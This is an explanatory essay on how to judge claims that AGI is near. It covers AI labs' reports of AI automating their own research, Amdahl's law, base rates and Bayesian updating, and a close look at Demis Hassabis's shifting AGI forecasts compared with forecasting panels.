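If AI can do AI research, a list of missing parts needn't be complete, because AI could discover the unlisted parts as well as supply the listed ones. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

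OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices customers pay. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Researchers wrote more code and ran more experiments, though the company admits that its computing power also grew.

The same post also describes the intern's limits. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. An agent would need to be good at this kind of planning and judgment to find a gap that nobody has noticed.

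OpenAI made all these measurements itself and used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may have been harder than the rest. But it also published figures that make its intern look less independent, so the post is more informative than a bare announcement.

Anthropic published a different measure eleven days later. It rated its research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports these results for August:

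| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or above | At least does large chunks of the work under close direction | More than 90% |
| AL4 | Does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises | 26%, up from less than 1% in February |
| AL5 | Works with no human involvement | None |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic also chose the tasks and, as it notes, used its own models to make the ratings. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make later figures more convincing.

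A jump from less than 1% to 26% in six months sounds explosive, but it measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. When AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest limits the gain. If that part takes a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by this factor, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose programming takes half the time spent on a research project. If AI made programming ten times as fast, the project would go 1.8 times as fast, and even a thousandfold speedup in programming would only about double the project's speed. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would speed up by about 35%.

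Anthropic has run into this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic could let Claude review the code too, but then it would depend on Claude to catch Claude's mistakes.

Google has made a similar claim with less to support it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said that AI models increasingly help build better ones and that this explains the recent leap in Google's models. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) gives no figure for the effect.

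The best independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues, from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, gave leading AI agents the central questions of two good papers. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

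The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. This fits OpenAI's finding that its researchers seldom delegate high-level planning. But two papers are a tiny sample, and authors who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The experiment came out in July, before Astra, so it can't show what newer agents would do. Kirgis and colleagues call their evidence early.

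AI could still help find the missing parts without original ideas. Demski thinks a shortage of people to implement ideas has held the field back more than a shortage of ideas. A professor may have a design for a mind that would take successive graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could build such designs in a few weeks, researchers could quickly try all the old proposals. Their new ideas would also improve, because they would soon learn which ones failed.

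Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up the research, but thinks it is unlikely to make the research that matters go more than about twice as fast. He thinks most researchers never have the kind of idea that is missing, so giving them ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce ten times as many of these ideas.

The benefit of faster engineering depends largely on whether the solution is already in the literature. Researchers have tested many remedies for catastrophic forgetting only on small networks. If one of them would work in a large model, agents that do the engineering could help to find it, although each full-scale test would still need a lot of computing power. If none of them would, faster engineering will mainly show sooner that they fail, until somebody has a better idea.

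Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also depend on the strength of the feedback, meaning how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible. A small difference in feedback can determine whether the result is a useful boost or an explosion. Suppose AI gets 10% better, which helps researchers improve it by another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. The gains add up to 20%. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, they add up to 100%. If each is at least as large as the one before, the total keeps growing until something else runs out, such as computing power.

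Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. The companies' figures can't show whether he is right, because they mostly measure how much work agents do. If comparable advances in AI took steadily less time and computing power, that would be better evidence of strong feedback.

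## How should a new claim be judged?

Anyone who hears that AGI is close has to judge the claim long before events can settle it. These eight steps may help:

1. Identify the kind of claim.
2. Fix the definition of AGI.
3. Extract a statement that could prove false by a certain date.
4. Look for hidden assumptions.
5. Ask what mechanism would produce the result.
6. Find out who has checked the evidence.
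7. Look up the speaker's earlier predictions.
8. Set the claim against a base rate, then adjust for the evidence.

Steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 come largely from the toolbox for assessing AI predictions that Armstrong and colleagues put together in 2014.

### From a slogan to a testable statement

A claim may be about theory, method, what is still missing, whether AGI already exists, or when it will arrive, and each kind needs different evidence. A claim may also depend on someone acting on it. Altman's "we know how to build AGI" is what Armstrong and colleagues call a plan, a prediction that whoever carries it out will succeed. The prediction is wrong if someone carries out the plan and doesn't get AGI, but not if nobody tries, which is how Goertzel could defend his ten-year forecast.

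The definition of AGI should be the speaker's own at the time of the claim. If the speaker, like Brockman and Huang, never gave one, nothing could show the claim to be false, and there is little point in going on to the other steps.

A precise forecast is useful even when it is wrong, because anyone can see how far off it was. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score that one without knowing how often a weather forecast can be wrong and still count as reliable.

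One could restate "General intelligence is mostly solved" as, for example, the prediction that by the end of 2029, one system will do a month's work in each of 20 named desk jobs as well as the median employee, and that its developers will have used no training method unknown in 2026. The person who made the claim may object to the new wording, but Armstrong and colleagues don't think that invalidates it, as long as it is the most reasonable version available and not a caricature.

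Some bold claims turn out to be modest when read closely. Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. His argument still allows for a program that does better than any person in every situation a person will ever meet.

The statement should also come with a probability. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time judged the odds well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but was far too confident if they gave each one 90%.

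### Hidden assumptions and fragile trends

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible. A consistent formal system above a certain complexity has a true sentence it can't prove, called its Gödel sentence, and Lucas thought people could see that their own Gödel sentences were true. Armstrong and colleagues found that this argument tacitly assumes a program on a real computer would behave like an ideal reasoner who instantly proves everything provable. Real programs may be more like people, who don't do this. Both sides can now argue about that assumption, which is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

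People who say that AGI is near often assume that money and electricity won't run out, or that good test scores carry over to real jobs. Stating these assumptions weakens the claim. For example, "AGI by 2029" becomes "AGI by 2029 if investment keeps growing and somebody solves continual learning". The longer version is more likely to be true, but it doesn't apply if investment falls.

Assumptions are harder to find when a claim rests on a trend, because a graph doesn't show what caused the trend. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They try this on the economist Robin Hanson's argument that brain growth, hunting, farming and industry form a series of revolutions whose timing helps to predict the next one. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, so the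 dates in the series seem too accidental to support a prediction.

Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does much better. It is hard to think of a small change in history that would have broken the trend, as long as technological civilisation carried on. Trying to do so suggests a hidden assumption, that the trend needed a free market.

METR's time horizon for coding tasks probably comes somewhere between these two. Much of its recent growth came from reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, and from the investment that followed ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had flopped, companies would probably have bought far fewer computers, and the time horizon would be shorter today. An optimist can answer that several companies were working on similar methods, so one of them would soon have succeeded anyway. The test doesn't settle this argument, but it shows that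 the two sides disagree about how much the trend depended on a few lucky events.

A forecast based on a mechanism is easier to test than one based on a trend because it implies that certain things should happen along the way. People who expect AI agents to discover the missing parts should expect those agents to do well on open research questions soon. People who expect larger training runs to be enough should expect the next model to improve at jobs nobody trained it for. If the expected progress doesn't happen, the forecast loses support well before its final date.

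### Who checks and who keeps score

The best evidence is the kind outsiders can check themselves, like the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A test that an independent organisation ran is weaker, and a figure that only the company has measured is weaker still.

Forecasters shouldn't grade their own predictions. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade as many as they could, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments: 228 true or weakly true, 245 false or weakly false, and 58 impossible to classify. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

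Many of Kurzweil's predictions were quite specific, so Armstrong and colleagues found even the volunteers' verdict impressive. They concluded that his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more attention than his judgement.

Independent scorekeepers can be unfair too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small public website, had settled five forecasts and counted only one as a hit, the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The sample is tiny, and the site picks "the loudest public predictions". One of the four misses is Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, though he wrote only that they "may" do so.

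A speaker's fame can also make a weak argument seem stronger. When someone makes a prediction outside their own field, Armstrong and colleagues recommend imagining that it came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury. If it then seems less convincing, the listener was relying on the speaker's reputation.

### Seventy years without AGI

Laplace's rule of succession is a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Tom Davidson applied it to AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He treated each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as one attempt, with the same unknown chance of success every time. The rule starts from the assumption that every value of that chance, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. After $n$ failed years, the probability of success within the next $k$ years is then:

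$$P = \frac{k}{n + k + 1}$$

By 2026, 70 years of attempts had failed to produce AGI. That gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, that it arrives in the next year and 3/74, or 4%, that it arrives within the next three.

Davidson thinks the rule's starting probabilities are far too high for such an ambitious project. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In the version he mainly uses, if the first-year chance is 1 in $N$, the formula becomes $k/(n+k+N-1)$.

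| Assumption | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 2000 | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 100, counting from 1956 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300, counting from 1956 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Davidson considers 2000 as an alternative start date because computers as powerful as a brain may have become affordable around then. He chose his first-year chances partly by looking at other research efforts. He lists 11 major scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years, which is close to AI's present age. But a list of achievements can't show how often such efforts fail, and he calls all his arguments of this kind fairly weak.

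His estimates rise if he counts researchers or computing power instead of years, because both were growing so fast that the coming years would contain unusually many "attempts". He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8% after combining several ways of counting and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

These figures are only a starting point, because they leave out how good current systems are. Every technology that arrives does so after a run of failed predictions. George Cayley set out the basic design of the modern aeroplane in 1799. Counting from then, Laplace's rule would have given powered flight about a 1% chance at the end of 1902 of arriving in 1903, the year it did. Anyone who had watched the Wright brothers steer their new glider in the autumn of 1902 had good reason to put the chance much higher.

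Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI. By the end of 2026, the same omission could just as well be making them too low.

### How far a statement should move the estimate

The numbers in this part are illustrative. To adjust an estimate for new evidence, it is easiest to work with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

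$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if AGI is near})}{P(\text{evidence if AGI is not near})}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 4. An insider then says it is near. If the insider is twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

| Starting estimate | Evidence 1.1 times as likely if AGI is near | Twice as likely | Ten times as likely |
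|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 52% | 67% | 91% |

A chief executive's routine optimism belongs in the column for 1.1. A cautious person who changes his or her mind provides more information.

Listeners also have to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. If three executives each make a statement that deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, doubling the odds three times would raise the estimate from 20% to 67%. That would be a mistake if all three were just reacting to the same benchmark.

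An independent check strengthens evidence by ruling out a false result. Suppose a result has a 60% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't, and that a company without the result would still announce it 30% of the time, whether by mistake or on purpose. A listener who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near should raise that estimate to 29% after the announcement, and to 43% once outsiders have confirmed the result.

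However, checking a result doesn't make it more relevant to whether AGI is close. Two people can be equally sure that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct and still choose very different likelihood ratios. Someone who thinks mathematics is a special case would expect such proofs almost as often if AGI were far away as if it were close.

### Hassabis says two to three years

In an October 2026 profile in *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, Demis Hassabis said he now expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer."

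Hassabis's earlier forecasts appear in several outlets. StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind* reports his March 2025 forecast, and RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет* reports his December 2025 forecast. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him at Davos in January and at Stanford a few months later. The April forecast is in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

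| When he spoke | What he said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 |
| Around June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

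Free Press Journal says the exact trajectory is disputed because outlets cite different earlier figures. The profile compares the new forecast with the "three to five years" he had given earlier in 2026, which makes the change look small. But in the nine months from January, the middle of his range moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029.

The forecast date depends on a list of missing parts that somebody still has to supply. He defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. At Davos he had described a more demanding target, which included creativity at the level of Einstein, Picasso or Mozart and "physical intelligence", such as an athlete's control of the body. The shorter definition doesn't mention bodies. If he no longer requires physical skill, part of the change in date comes from an easier target rather than faster progress.

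A testable version of the claim would be that by the end of October 2029, a single system will have every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to invent a major scientific theory. Hassabis gave no probability, but "expects" ought to mean more than 50%.

He assumes that the remaining discoveries will come quickly. In December he guessed that AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs as big as AlphaGo or the transformer, and by April he put the chance that no big idea was missing at about even. Suppose, again for illustration, that the other 50% is split evenly between one missing idea and two, and that researchers find an idea of that size every four years on average. They would then have about a 53% chance of finding at least one within three years, and a 17% chance of finding at least two. The chance that they would have every idea they need by then is 50% + (25% × 53%) +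 (25% × 17%), or about 68%. So his forecast is consistent with his other statements, but only if AGI follows as soon as the ideas exist.

He has said less in public about the mechanism. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with AI agents, which he has described as a practice run for AGI. The Paper (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”*, also cites his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. The company says its software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting the hardest cases of how proteins bind to other molecules. That would be a fine achievement in a narrow field, but it has little to do with continual learning. In April, Hassabis said that scaling was still delivering results, though somewhat less than at first.

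Outsiders can't check much of this. Isomorphic's accuracy figure comes from the company itself, and Hassabis may have seen results inside Google that outsiders haven't. He made his forecast a month before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it can't have been based on that release.

Hassabis's record is good but short. After DeepMind published its work on Atari games, he told his staff that they would one day win a Nobel Prize with this technology, and in 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared the prize in chemistry. He had set no date, and people remember the remark because it came true. His co-founder Shane Legg made DeepMind's original forecast in 2010, that AGI would take 20 years. The 20 years aren't up yet, and Hassabis said in April that the forecast was "pretty much on track".

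His incentives are mixed. He is now chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which Mathur reports will spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. He has also admitted using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. But he flatly rejected Altman's suggestion in January that AGI had already come and gone, so he doesn't accept every optimistic claim about AGI.

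The words "updating nearer and nearer" are a little worrying. If Hassabis already expects to name an earlier date next year, he should move his forecast now. If a real surprise prompted each revision, the next surprise could make his date earlier or later.

A ratio of 2 seems fairly generous for Hassabis's statement. It would raise Laplace's 4% to 8%. A reader who had already reached 20% because of the results of 2026 would move to 33%. That may be too high, because Hassabis has seen the same public results, and the reader should adjust only for what Hassabis knows beyond them.

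### How his forecast compares with others

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions has separate forecasts for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a set of fixed tests | August 2028 |
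| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | AI that outperforms top professionals in every desk occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's definition is much more exact than Hassabis's. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same post sets a higher standard, top human performance, so panellists may have had different targets in mind.

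The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying these medians is crude, but it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, ten years after Hassabis's range ends.

Definitions explain part of the spread. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although they come from the same website and probably from many of the same people. Wording can matter even more. In Grace's surveys, researchers gave far later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks.

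But definitions probably don't explain why Hassabis expects AGI so much earlier than the panel does. He requires AI that can produce original theories and works of genius, while the panel requires only AI that performs as well as very good professionals. If they agreed about the pace of progress, his forecast should be later than the panel's. The panel does have stricter conditions on price and availability, but prices would have to stay high for a very long time to explain a 20-year gap.

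The panel's question adds another delay because it asks whether more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and experts could take years to agree or might never do so. This kind of question is easy to misreport as a forecast of the event itself. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanked the institute for revising its post and report after criticism of how it had described a question of this type.

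Much of the disagreement remains even when people answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to differences between experts. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

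The panel's dates may be too late, judging by its record. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI did so in 2026. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. These results justify moving the panel's dates earlier, but nobody knows by how much, because how well people forecast milestones has so far revealed little about whose AGI dates to trust.

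AI may soon help judge the parts of a claim that people can check. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and are much quicker and cheaper than a team of superforecasters. He adds that researchers still don't know how much of this skill carries over to less ordinary questions. The arrival of AGI is certainly one of those, but a reader could already ask an AI forecaster whether, by the end of 2027, any company will release a model that retains what it learns from its users.

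The same procedure applies to sceptics. Marcus endorsed the definition that Hassabis gave at Davos and wrote that "we won't see AGI this decade". Their disagreement is unusually clear because they can't both be right if they keep to that definition. Marcus gave no probability, and he relied on the reasons Hassabis had offered in January, some of which may be out of date. The base rate favours his forecast, which makes it the easier one to make. He has also been doubtful about AI for many years, so further doubt from him should change a listener's view about as little as routine optimism does.
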